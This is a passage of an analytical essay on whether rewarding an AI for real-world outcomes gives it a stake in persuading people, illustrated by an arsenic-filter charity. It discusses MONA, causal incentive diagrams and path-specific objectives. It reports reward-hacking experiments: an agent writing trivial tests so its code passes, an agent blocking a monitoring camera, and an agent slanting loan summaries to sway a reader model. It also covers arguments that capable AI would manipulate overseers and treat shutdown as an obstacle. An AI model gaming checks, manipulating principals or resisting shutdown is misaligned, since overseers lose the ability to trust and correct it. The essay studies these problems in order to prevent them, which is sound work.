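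Historians also criticised Latour. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Bruno Latour* (1991), Simon Schaffer accused him of treating matter as if it were alive. Schaffer argued that Latour gave the microbes so much of the credit that he neglected the human work of getting rivals such as Robert Koch to accept Pasteur's experiments as evidence. In *Bruno's (No History Required) Tour of the Past*, Schuster (1989) agreed that historians construct their accounts of the past, but complained that Latour leaves out the professional standards those accounts have to meet. That criticism is fair to make of *Science in Action*, which moves quickly between engines, vaccines and battleships and uses each to make the point at hand.

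None of these critics argued that good science spreads by itself. Collins and Bloor, if anything, gave people a larger part in settling scientific disputes than Callon did. The disagreement is mostly about whether scallops and microbes belong in a sociological explanation, and an AI developer doesn't have to take a side on that.

Another weakness, which matters more for AI, is that "success requires allies" can become true by definition. One can describe the abandoned filters in Bangladesh as failed enrolment, because the families gave up their role, or as an engineering fault, because the water ran too slowly. If every failure counts as a shortage of allies, no case could show that allies were unnecessary.

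A more useful version of the claim is that engineers can't write a complete specification until they have dealt with the people involved. This version can be false, as it is for a theorem that a computer can check, where the statement to prove is complete before anyone tries to prove it. It looks largely true for household filters.

### From "needed" to "needed from the AI"

Suppose that no filter succeeds without allies. It is tempting to reason as follows:

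1. The filter will succeed only if somebody enrols the funder, the ministry and the households.
2. The AI is responsible for making the filter succeed.
3. So the AI must enrol them.

The argument fails at its second line, because the AI is responsible only for a design that meets the specification. A hospital needs surgeons and also needs someone to negotiate with insurers, but that doesn't mean the surgeons should do it. The third line would follow only if whoever designs a thing must also win allies for it, and Latour's own laboratory is a counterexample to that.

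The sociologists do show that people learn about the design while they are winning allies. Diesel's engineers learned what was wrong with the engine from customers who sent it back. The division of labour is still possible, but the specification is much less fixed than it looks.

The bargaining starts before the AI is involved. Suppose the funder will pay at most $30 a filter, the ministry insists on a test in its own laboratory, and a village committee wants a filter that fits under the spout of a hand pump. Each demand goes into the specification, so an AI that designs to the specification is serving the charity's allies, even if it has no information about them. That seems fine, because people made the deals.

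The limit is harder to keep after the handover. Suppose design A passes every test, the charity takes it to the ministry, and an official objects that no shop in the district sells the replacement cartridge. To get a new design, the charity's staff can add a requirement that the filter use only parts from a list of what local shops stock, or they can tell the AI that the ministry said no and ask it to try again.

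The bare refusal carries at most one bit of information, so ten yes-or-no verdicts could distinguish at most 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of official preferences. A parts list can carry far more, but its information is about shops and filters. The AI can use the refusal, which is information about the ministry, only by guessing what officials like.

The reward can change as well. An AI rewarded for meeting the parts list is still on specification reward. If the charity rewards it when the ministry says yes, that is outcome reward, whatever the charity calls it, and it may give the AI a stake in persuasion. This switch could happen without anyone deciding to make it, for example because a busy project officer forwards a rejection letter instead of working out what it means.

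So the staff have to turn objections into requirements, a job that neither "technical work" nor "enrolment" quite describes. They will sometimes get it wrong. Callon's biologists mistakenly thought that the fishermen wanted to restock the bay, and so did the fishermen's own delegates. An official who complains about cartridges may want the contract to go to a local manufacturer, and will then raise a new objection to a filter built from local parts. An AI that could question the official directly might find this out sooner. Keeping it away from the ministry delays the charity, and the delay is serious in a village where people are drinking arsenic.

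Promises to funders also cause trouble. If the staff tell the funder that the filter will last five years before anyone has tested it for one, the next specification will probably require five years. An honest reply might be that no $30 filter can last that long, but an AI that earns reward only for passing will be under pressure to hack the five-year test.

The division of labour also doesn't limit the influence an AI has through technical advice. Latour describes a car company whose managers wanted more efficient cars. Researchers convinced them that they needed fuel cells, then that fuel cells depended on the behaviour of electrodes, and then that the research should start with a single pore of a single electrode. The board ended up supporting research on the pore, believing it was still pursuing better cars. An AI could do something similar by reporting that arsenic removal depends on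 iron, that iron varies with the season, and that the charity should therefore pay for two years of groundwater sampling. This may be excellent advice, but it would use up the budget for filters, and the charity's staff would struggle to challenge it unless someone else could check each step.

This matters less the more settled a project is. Callon notes that once alliances have stabilised, people's roles become distinct and they separate technical problems from social ones more often, though never completely while a dispute continues. In Kuruabahi, the village in Assam, the households, the volunteers and the refinery company already know their roles. If an AI had to find a cheaper substitute for one of the three chemicals, people could almost finish writing its specification on the first day. But for a district's first arsenic filter, the charity should expect to rewrite the specification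 several times.

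## The view that rewarding results gives the AI a stake in persuasion

An AI that is rewarded for clean wells has something to gain from persuading everyone whose consent is needed to clean them. This worry comes from what the reward depends on, which people can work out in advance by drawing a diagram. It applies even if the AI has no bad intentions or desire for power.

### Tracing the path to the reward

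Everitt and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, which shows a decision problem as boxes joined by arrows. The boxes represent the AI's decision, its reward and whatever else matters to the problem. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow into the decision means that the AI knows the value of the box it comes from when it chooses.

An AI can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the AI's decision to its reward, whatever numbers are attached to the diagram. Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone can't narrow the possibilities further, because for each variable on such a path, at least some numbers would give the AI the incentive.

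In the filter project, the decision is a design plus the report that comes with it. Three chains of arrows lead away from it:

- design → laboratory result
- design → whether the filter works in a real well → clean water
- design and report → adoption → clean water

Adoption here covers the decisions of the charity's staff, the funder, the ministry and the households. Under outcome reward, an arrow also runs from clean water to the reward, so the decision can affect the reward through adoption. Under specification reward, the only arrow into the reward comes from the laboratory result. The AI still affects adoption, because an odd-looking filter will put some families off, but this doesn't change its reward.

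A design reaches the ministry only if the charity's own staff forward it. Rewarding outcomes therefore gives the AI a stake in what its human principals decide before anyone else does.

There is no incentive to control a variable that the decision cannot affect, even if controlling it would be useful. Less arsenic in the groundwater would mean more clean wells, but no filter design changes the geology, so there is no arrow from the decision to the groundwater.

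Rewarding the AI for meeting a specification keeps its reward independent of adoption only while the specification stays the same. Suppose that the ministry rejects a design, the staff rewrite the specification, and training adds up the AI's reward over both rounds. The first design can then affect the second reward, because it shapes the ministry's objection and therefore the new specification. The AI could gain by submitting a first design that provokes an objection it can easily meet. In *User maximization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the general mistake of making the user's instructions a variable inside the formula that the AI maximises. Designers who do this have told the AI to get easier instructions out of the user. Rewarding each round separately would remove this incentive.

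A system that only answers questions can also have a stake in what happens. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* studied whether such a system has an incentive to influence the world with its answer instead of passively predicting events. For example, if the charity publishes the system's forecasts and later rewards accuracy, self-fulfilling forecasts will score well.

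Everitt and colleagues note that the method needs known causal relationships and can't compare the strength of different incentives. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, add that it is often unclear which boxes to draw. The charity might draw the ministry as one box or as twenty, one per official, and only the second diagram would show a favour to one official.

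### Which filter the AI submits

To see how much adoption matters to the AI, the charity needs numbers. The ones below are invented.

| Submission | Filter works in | Households adopt it at | Clean water at | Filter in use but failing at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with a plain report | 95% of wells | 30% of wells | 28.5% of wells | 1.5% of wells |
| A with a tailored pitch | 95% | 60% | 57% | 3% |
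| B with a plain report | 80% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The clean water figure is the first figure multiplied by the second, so for A with a plain report it is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. This assumes adoption is equally likely at wells where the filter works and wells where it doesn't.

If the laboratory test tracks how often each filter works, an AI on specification reward submits A. It has no reason to include or omit the pitch, because A scores the same either way. An AI on outcome reward submits A with the pitch, which doubles the number of clean wells. To beat that, a pitch for B would have to push B's adoption above 71%, and people who already know B may have less to learn from a pitch.

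Now suppose the charity bans pitches because persuasion is supposed to be the charity's job. A with a plain report scores 0.285 and B scores 0.40, so an AI rewarded for outcomes submits B. The AI then influences adoption through its choice of design instead of through the report.

The formal definition of the incentive gives the same result. There is an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal way of choosing,

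E[U given X_d] ≠ E[U]

E[U] is the expected reward from the AI's best decision, given what it knows. The left side is the expected reward from that decision if X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision d. With pitches banned, the best decision is B, with an expected reward of 0.40. If B kept its reliability but had the 30% adoption that A would get, the expected reward would drop to 0.80 × 0.30, or 0.24. The two sides differ, so the incentive remains under the ban. Under specification reward, the same change in adoption would not affect the expected reward.

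The ban is also hard to write, because a sentence like "Design A removes more arsenic than any filter now on sale" is both a useful fact and a good sales line. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews many attempts to define manipulation precisely enough to build an AI that reliably avoids it, and concludes that none is very promising. The charity could make do with a cruder rule, such as a fixed form with spaces for test results, but a stricter form would not affect the choice between A and B.

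The AI may not be wrong to submit B. Out of 1,000 wells, B gives clean water at 400, while A with a plain report gives it at 285, so the charity might well choose B itself.

Households may adopt B because they already know how to clean it and where to buy parts, in which case its familiarity is an engineering advantage. Or they may confuse it with a better filter that looks the same. The reward is 0.40 either way, so training on it can't teach the AI to tell good reasons for adoption from bad ones.

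The reward also leaves out people who trust a filter that doesn't work. B leaves 100 wells with such filters and A leaves 15. If each of these wells counts against the project c times as much as a clean well counts for it, A with a plain report is better when 285 − 15c is greater than 400 − 100c, which means c is above about 1.35. The value of c is for the charity to judge. It could easily be that high if families with a failing filter would otherwise have walked to a safe well, but it is probably lower if they would have drunk the same water anyway.

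People's own efforts at enrolment also affect which design the AI submits. A beats B once its adoption passes 0.40 / 0.95, or about 42%. If the charity's staff can raise A's adoption from 30% to 45% by talking to the villages, an AI that is rewarded for outcomes and expects this will submit A without any pitch. So the better people are at enrolment, the less an AI gains by designing around their failures. This is fairly hopeful for the division of labour, but it depends on the AI accurately forecasting what the staff will achieve.

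Everitt and colleagues discuss a partial remedy for a system that recommends posts. Rewarding it for clicks gives it an incentive to influence the user's opinions, for example by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. As long as that model predicts what the original user would click, the system gets no reward for changing the user's mind. The charity could do the same by scoring designs on how many households, as they were before the project began, would adopt them. The pitch would no longer raise a design's score, but B would still beat A by 0.40 to 0.285.

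### A plan or a habit

An AI could submit B by planning, which is outcome-steering in the full sense. It predicts that households will accept B and reject A, compares the results, and chooses B.

Training could also produce the same choice without any forecast. Over many projects, the designs that happened to look familiar earned more reward, so the model became more likely to produce familiar-looking designs. It may have no idea why they did well. In the simplest case, with two designs to choose between, the average push towards B in each round of reinforcement learning is proportional to

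p(1 − p)(R_B − R_A)

where p is how often the model currently submits B, and R_A and R_B are the average rewards. If the model submits B half the time and pitches are banned, the push is 0.25 × 0.115, or about 0.029, under outcome reward. Under specification reward it is 0.25 × −0.15, or about −0.038, which moves the model towards A. Nothing in the formula refers to what the model knows about people. Keeping a model ignorant of them, as Hubinger's STEM AI does, would therefore block the plan but not the habit, if its developers used outcome reward.

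In a written conversation from September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky discussed a similar case in animals when Ngo asked where in a cat's brain the goal-seeking happens. Yudkowsky replied that when a cat fails to catch a mouse, small changes may occur throughout its brain. Later the cat may simply react, with no obvious search for a plan, so someone who inspected its brain for a plan might not find one. Its reactions still work together to catch mice because past failures shaped them.

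A model that plans may mention the ministry in its written reasoning, where an engineer can read it, but a model with a habit will give its ordinary technical reasons for B, and may give them sincerely. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" only for systems that can be understood as reasoning about how a behaviour affects some objective, so a charity that looked only for intent would miss the habit.

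A habit is more limited in other ways. If the model submits B only once in 100 attempts, the push towards B is about 25 times weaker than if it submitted B half the time, and a design it never tries can't earn reward. Each result from a well also takes two years, so developers would struggle to collect the thousands of results that this sort of learning tends to need, whereas a website can collect that many clicks within hours. A habit learned from one country's ministries may also fail in the next country, but a planner could work out what the new officials like.

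### People as "just another wrench"

Several writers expect capable AI systems to take the planned route and treat people as one more thing to arrange on the way to a result. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if an advanced AI wants anything that involves steps with its programmers or users, it has by default an incentive to "optimize" those people too. This is close to the path test put into words, but it adds the important assumption that the AI wants something and is good at getting it.

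Ngo suggested in the 2021 conversation that an AI might be safer if it only wrote plans for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans. If it picks plans that lead to a certain result once people follow them, he saw no obvious reason it should matter that the output was "fed through the causal systems called humans". He gave the example of an AI that designs molecular machines, where he saw no obvious difference to safety between the AI sending its DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and a person reading them and retyping them into an email.

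That argument is strong against a person who only retypes, but weaker against an engineer who compares designs and sends some back, because the AI doesn't control the engineer's refusals unless it can predict them and work around them. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* gives Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting this defence to fail against a very powerful system. People can't tell from an output whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a world that nobody fully understands. Human raters also make predictable errors, so a system that learns exactly what earns their approval learns the errors too. A system rewarded by people can also earn reward by deceiving them.

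The point about predictable errors applies to filters even if the AI isn't superintelligent. If households reliably overrate filters that look familiar, rewarding outcomes rewards the AI for making filters look familiar. The point about consequences applies less well, because an engineer can measure whether filter A or B removes more arsenic without foreseeing everything a new filter will do in a village.

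Ngo asked whether training could push a system toward spending 99% of its time on the technical problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. Water filters are much less dangerous, but the share of time is a poor measure there too. A pitch might be one paragraph in a long technical report, and in the invented figures that paragraph doubles the number of clean wells.

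Ngo also proposed a more useful measure, which compares the extra reward a system gets from starting to model people with the extra reward it gets from better engineering. A with a plain report earns 0.285. Perfect engineering would raise the filter's reliability from 95% to 100%, which adds 0.015, while the pitch adds 0.285, or 19 times as much. Under specification reward, the same engineering adds five percentage points and the pitch adds nothing. If real projects resemble this example, an AI on outcome reward gains far more from studying households than from studying arsenic, at least once its filter is good.

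Yudkowsky objected that an AI can gain an ability without being rewarded for it. Evolution favored humans who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could later build nuclear reactors, even though building them had never given humans an evolutionary advantage. An AI trained only to engineer could likewise become good at influencing people. He compared separating the two skills to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default" when asked whether an AI could be good only at designing molecular machines, without being superhuman at manipulating people.

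But the blue-car argument is about ability, and an AI on specification reward would still have no incentive to use that ability on a ministry. Yudkowsky himself conceded that a planner which considered only hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, and that proving theorems for a machine to check, with no need to explain them to people, looked a lot easier to make safe. He doubted that such restricted systems could do anything big enough to protect the world from other AIs, but that is much harder than supplying a district with water filters.

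Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what long projects require. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps returning to that target whatever gets in its way, regardless of whether it feels anything. Long real-world projects constantly run into surprises, so a system that reliably finishes them must be good at getting round obstacles. Soares calls such a system a "wrench-remover", where a wrench is anything that disrupts its plans. If its makers try to shut it down, they become "just another wrench" for it to remove.

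On this view, a ministry's refusal is the same kind of obstacle as iron in the groundwater. Soares adds that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on. For example, humans evolved to have children but invented birth control. A filter AI rewarded for clean wells might therefore pursue something that usually went along with them, such as signed permits.

How far this applies depends on how much of the project the AI runs. Designing a filter to a fixed specification can be a short job with few surprises that involve people, while getting it into use across a district takes years and involves many such surprises. Soares's argument is strongest for this longer work, which the division of labour leaves to people, but rewarding the AI for outcomes brings it back in. A later reviewer of the post, who thought it ignored the real counterarguments, pointed out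 that an AI could want a result but also want to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. The reviewer also mentioned keeping people in the loop so that no AI pursues a long project alone, which is roughly what the charity is trying to do.

### Gwern on why tools become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, addresses the division of labour more directly. A tool AI only computes and displays answers, and people decide what to do with them. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2011, gave the example of Google Maps, which shows the best route but has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. Gwern describes a drug-discovery version in which the AI picks out promising chemicals while doctors run the trials and decide what to give patients.

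Even displaying an answer involves choosing how to word it. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools versus agents* that the summary is nearly the whole problem. If a tool ranks its plans by whether people would later agree that the summary was good, the top-ranked plan could be to kill everyone, summarised as "cure all humans". The example is deliberately absurd, but a filter report scored on whether the staff liked it would have a milder version of the same fault.

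Gwern's first argument against tools is economic. People slow the work down, and speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If human oversight takes half the time of each decision, no improvement to the AI can make the process more than twice as fast. In a two-year filter project where design takes a month and enrolment takes the rest, even instant design would save only about 4% of the time, so enrolment is the obvious next thing to automate.

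The second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An AI that could visit the villages and question families would probably design a better filter than one that waited for a specification. Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that, with enough data, an agent should do at least as well as any tool, because it can always decline to act, which makes it a tool.

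That proof deserves some suspicion when the score depends on people's decisions. The agent does at least as well as the tool because it has more options, and in the filter example the extra option is the pitch. An agent that is allowed to pitch scores 0.57 and a tool that isn't scores 0.40, even though the agent has no more information about arsenic. The higher score is a real gain for the villages if the pitch is honest, but otherwise it partly measures how well the AI misled them.

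Gwern's essay is most useful for explaining why anyone would choose to reward outcomes. People want to reach their destination, and good directions are only a proxy for that, just as a laboratory score is only a proxy for clean water. Gwern also notes that Google Maps changes traffic across whole cities because so many drivers follow it. By Karnofsky's account, Google Maps has no stake in where those drivers go, so a system can have a great deal of influence over people without an incentive to use that influence.

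### From an incentive to behaviour

An AI won't necessarily act on an incentive. Carroll and colleagues list possible reasons, including too little data, too little training, a model that isn't capable enough, and training that settles on a decent strategy without finding a better one. At least three further conditions must hold before rewarding results leads to persuasion.

To have a stake in persuasion, the AI must be able to change what people do. Carroll and colleagues note that a system whose outputs hardly affect people may have no incentive to change them, because trying isn't worth the effort. If the best possible pitch raised A's adoption only from 30% to 31%, the AI would gain less than one percentage point of clean wells.

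An AI with a stake in persuasion also needs an opportunity to persuade. Restricting it to written text removes many of its ways of acting on the world, but Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) warn in *Alignment of Language Agents* that a sufficiently intelligent system might still manipulate its human gatekeepers into giving it more ways to act. Opportunities also add up over time. A recommender can't get someone addicted with a single post, but it might with a thousand. An AI that submits one design and one report has far fewer chances to persuade than one that advises the charity every day for two years.

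Finally, training has to produce a tendency to use the opportunity. A capable model may have learned strong habits of plain reporting from other parts of its training, and a few rewards for pitching may not undo them. Finding out whether they would requires experiments, since a diagram can't settle it.

This reply is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because an incentive pushes the AI's errors in one direction. Suppose a model varies its reports at random, and some versions happen to flatter the ministry. Specification reward does not favour those versions, so they should become more or less common only by chance. Under outcome reward, they score slightly higher each time, so the model drifts towards them even though neither it nor anyone else planned this.

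Removing the incentive doesn't remove the influence either. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how to train an agent with no incentive to control a sensitive variable, but note that it may still affect that variable systematically as a side effect. They consider the method safe only where accidental influence does little harm. That is probably true of households' choice of filter, but may not be true of their trust in the charity, which one bad filter could ruin.

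Models can also learn persuasion without being rewarded for it. Carroll and colleagues note that language models pick up persuasive and manipulative ways of writing from the internet. An AI on specification reward might still write a pitch for a filter, because it learned to write from people, and people who want funding write pitches. The charity can ask for a plain report instead and expect that further training won't undo the correction. Under outcome reward, each project that succeeded because of a pitch would train the model to pitch again.

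## The view that the AI's reward should stop where people take over

Fixing the AI's reward at the handover is one way to remove its stake in persuasion, because nothing the ministry or the households do later can change that reward. Specification reward does this, but it gives the AI no reason to look beyond the test. The methods MONA and path-specific objectives try to give the AI some foresight without giving it a stake in what people decide. Economists have studied a similar problem with employee bonuses, which can also reward the wrong work.

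### Reward for one step at a time

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar and colleagues divide a project into steps, each of which ends when the AI receives a reward or some response it could react to. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learns to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Under MONA, the AI learns to maximise only

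r_i^I + r_i^A

The first term is the immediate reward, such as a laboratory result, and the second is the approval reward. Training leaves out every later reward, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an instrumental control incentive over every later state of the project and every later reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the state its action directly produces and the two rewards for that step. The proof uses the path test of Everitt and colleagues. MONA doesn't count later rewards towards the current action, so no chain of arrows through a later state leads to anything the AI is trained to maximise.

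If the charity treats each submitted design as one step, the AI no longer gains by provoking an easy objection in the first round, and it gains nothing when the ministry signs. But it does gain when the charity's engineer thinks well of the design, so MONA makes the AI's reward depend on the engineer's opinion instead of the ministry's decision.

That is an improvement, though adoption can still affect the score, because the engineer may rate B higher for its appeal to households. But the engineer, rather than the AI, now works out what households like. An AI trained on sales might find that villagers trust filters with a blue lid and exploit this without anyone noticing. Under MONA, a blue lid earns extra approval only if the engineer already believes it helps, and the charity can ask the engineer why.

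### The coding and camera experiments

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a programming problem and had it first write ten tests for its own solution. A fixed copy of the same model checked that each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The model being trained then wrote the program, and its reward was mostly the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve.

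After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. The agent earned high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent received the same rewards for each step, but its training did not credit the tests with the reward for the program. It earned less reward in total and wrote better programs, including one that sorted the list.

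The charity would create the same incentive if it asked an AI to draft the laboratory test and then design a filter to pass it. With ordinary training, the AI could gain by drafting an easy test. MONA would remove that gain even if nobody noticed that the test was easy.

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses a hundredth of a point for each move. Its designers want it to push in one box, which the camera then detects, ending the game. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for two points.

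Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera, while MONA agents pushed in one box. For the approval reward, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how well a player who always behaved as intended would do from each position. They then added random errors to imitate a less reliable overseer. With large errors, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, which also made blocking the camera more likely. When they started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent learned to stop.

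Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reexamined the training data the original team had released. The ordinary agent ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and behaving as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm the original results but are not a new replication, because Heath did not repeat the full training.

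Heath also tried replacing the calculated approval with a learned approver, which is closer to what a charity would have. One simple model predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the difference between the two became the approval reward. No agent trained this way was seen to cheat, but the best one did the job only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, and points out that an agent which fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The trial is therefore very little evidence about safety, but it does suggest that a good approver may be harder to build than the original results imply.

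### When the approver watches someone decide

The most important result for enrolment comes from a third experiment, in which an agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues rigged the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the correct answer, and penalised summaries that mentioned it. An agent given ordinary training hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more warmly for some applicants than for others, while an agent trained with MONA did not.

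They then calculated approval differently. They gave each summary to a separate model that stayed fixed during training, let that model decide on the loan, and scored the summary by how the decision turned out. The agent still earned nothing for its own later decisions, but reward hacking came back, because the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the other model made the decisions that scored well.

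The other model was much like an official who reads a report and signs or refuses. Nobody told the agent to persuade the model, and the summaries contained no forbidden words. The agent learned to influence its reader because its reward depended on what that reader decided, even though the decision was part of a training exercise and affected no real applicant.

A developer could easily repeat this mistake with filters. Results from real households take two years, so the developer might build simulated villagers, show them each report and count how many adopt the filter. Rewarding the AI for that count would train it to persuade simulated villagers, even though the count looks like a forecast. Much of what the AI learned would probably work on real villagers too.

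Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval by how safe they expect them to be. In the safest, overseers judge whether a step would help them finish the job themselves. In a less restrictive but still fairly safe version, they forecast how useful the step will be if the AI carries on. In the least safe, they let the whole project run and score the first step by the result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

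Better forecasters don't necessarily make the method safer. The researchers warn that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so reward the trick. Traders in a market on clean wells would likewise be right to price A higher with a tailored pitch than with a plain report, and the AI would learn to write such pitches. An overseer who wants to keep persuasion out of the score therefore has to ask a narrower question than how well the project will go.

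### Holding adoption at 30%

A path-specific objective scores an action only by the effects that reach the reward without passing through a delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues use that term in their 2022 paper for variables that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are one example, and a household's decision to trust a filter could be another.

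To use it, the charity would choose a default submission and forecast the adoption that this default would get. It would then score every submission as if it had got exactly that adoption:

score of a = E[U(a, Z_default)]

U is the outcome the charity cares about, here clean water, and Z_default is adoption under the default submission. Suppose the default submission is A with a plain report, and 30% of households would then adopt A.

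| Submission | Filter works in | Adoption held at | Path-specific score | Score under outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with a plain report | 95% of wells | 30% | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| A with a tailored pitch | 95% | 30% | 0.285 | 0.57 |
| B with a plain report | 80% | 30% | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Design A now earns the higher reward, and the pitch adds nothing. Design B's familiar look adds nothing either, so this method also removes the reward for influencing people through the choice of design, which a ban on pitches would not do.

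The filter that works more often ranks first here whichever default adoption rate is chosen, because the rate multiplies every score equally. With adoption held at 50%, A would score 0.475 and B 0.40. Drexler's suggestion of scoring advice as if the client followed it is the same calculation with adoption held at 100%.

A laboratory test that tracks reliability would also put A first, but this scheme can take its reliability figure from real wells. If iron clogs the filter after four months, the score falls, even though no laboratory test covered that. The AI's reward depends on how well its filter works in the village, not on how many villagers it persuades to use it.

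The AI can still respond to changes that other people bring about. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream. The short path gets it there while the ice cream is cold, for 10 points, and the long path gets it there after the ice cream has melted, for 1 point, but somebody is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent whose score holds the person's position fixed takes the long path, unless the person ends up in the river for some other reason, in which case it takes the short one. If the ministry drops a rule about imported cartridges, the AI can likewise use them in its next design, but it would have earned no reward for getting the rule dropped.

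To use the method, the charity's staff need a causal diagram with adoption drawn as a separate variable, and a forecast of adoption that doesn't depend on what the AI submits. They also have to work out how design B would perform with the adoption that design A would have got, a combination nobody will ever observe. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify such effects, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

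The wells example makes the awkward assumption that a filter is equally reliable whoever adopts it. Perhaps B works in 80% of wells partly because the families who choose it already know how to clean it. Among the families who would have adopted A, B might work in only 65%. The charity could find out by giving filters to households at random, but then it would have to persuade some families to use a filter they didn't choose.

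The 2022 paper also tests the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users grew fonder of whatever the system showed them. Treating their preferences as delicate slowed this change without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. It didn't stop the change, because even random recommendations altered what users liked.

### What economists found about paying for several tasks

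Employers had this problem long before AI developers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. They suggest using weak incentives, dividing the tasks into separate jobs, and limiting what employees may do besides their main work.

Weak incentives can work better than strong ones when only part of a job can be measured. For example, a homeowner may be able to measure how fast a contractor works but not how carefully. The contractor will work a reasonable number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and care. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the contractor will spend every hour on speed because that pays more. If a job done without any care is worthless, the homeowner gets nothing of value. With only a fixed wage,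 the contractor has no reason to favour either and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best bonus for speed is therefore zero, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure. If careless work is worth something, the best bonus may be small instead of zero.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes a variant that is closer to persuasion, in which a second activity raises the measured result without creating any value. Suppose the charity pays a human engineer a commission α on filter orders. Orders go up by d with effort on the design and by b with effort on flattering brochures, but only d is worth anything to the charity. If each kind of effort costs the engineer half its square, the engineer chooses d = b = α. The total gain, after subtracting both costs, is

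α − α²/2 − α²/2 = α − α²

The gain is largest at α = 1/2, where it is 1/4. At a full commission of α = 1 it is zero, because the brochures waste everything that the better design adds. If the charity can ban brochures, the gain becomes α − α²/2, and the best commission is 1, which gives a gain of 1/2, twice the maximum without a ban. Cutting the commission reduces the waste but also makes the engineer work less on the design. An enforceable ban removes the waste, so the charity can pay the full commission for good design.

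This works less well for an AI. People find extra work costly, and that cost is why a smaller commission leads to fewer brochures. If a developer halves every reward, the best-scoring submission stays the same. A weak incentive for an AI has to mean that outcomes make up a small share of its total score. Suppose outcomes have weight w and the laboratory result has weight 1 − w. With pitches banned, A beats B when

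0.15(1 − w) > 0.115w

which means when w is below about 57%. So the charity could let real results count for as much as half the score and still get the more reliable filter. But if the AI can pitch, A with a pitch beats A with a plain report at any weight above zero, because the pitch costs nothing in the laboratory. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour, which would give pitching a cost. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out in the MONA paper that distance from the original behaviour has no direct connection to danger.

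The argument for separating jobs carries over better. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can divide many small tasks between two identical workers should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the rest, with weak ones. That is close to a formal case for leaving enrolment to people. The AI would get strong rewards for removing arsenic, and salaried staff would deal with the ministry. They admit that their model exaggerates how freely employers can separate tasks, since a worker who produces the output also affects its quality. The charity has the same difficulty with the report, because the designer is best placed to write it but would also find it the best place for a pitch.

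Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict employees' outside activities more when performance is hard to measure and bonuses are therefore weak. They observe that an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls far more easily than a rule that calls may take up 2% of the day. They also show that an employer can be right to forbid an activity worth more than one it allows, if the forbidden activity would tempt people to spend too long on it. By the same reasoning, the charity could forbid its AI to pitch and leave that to its staff, even though a pitch can do a lot of good.

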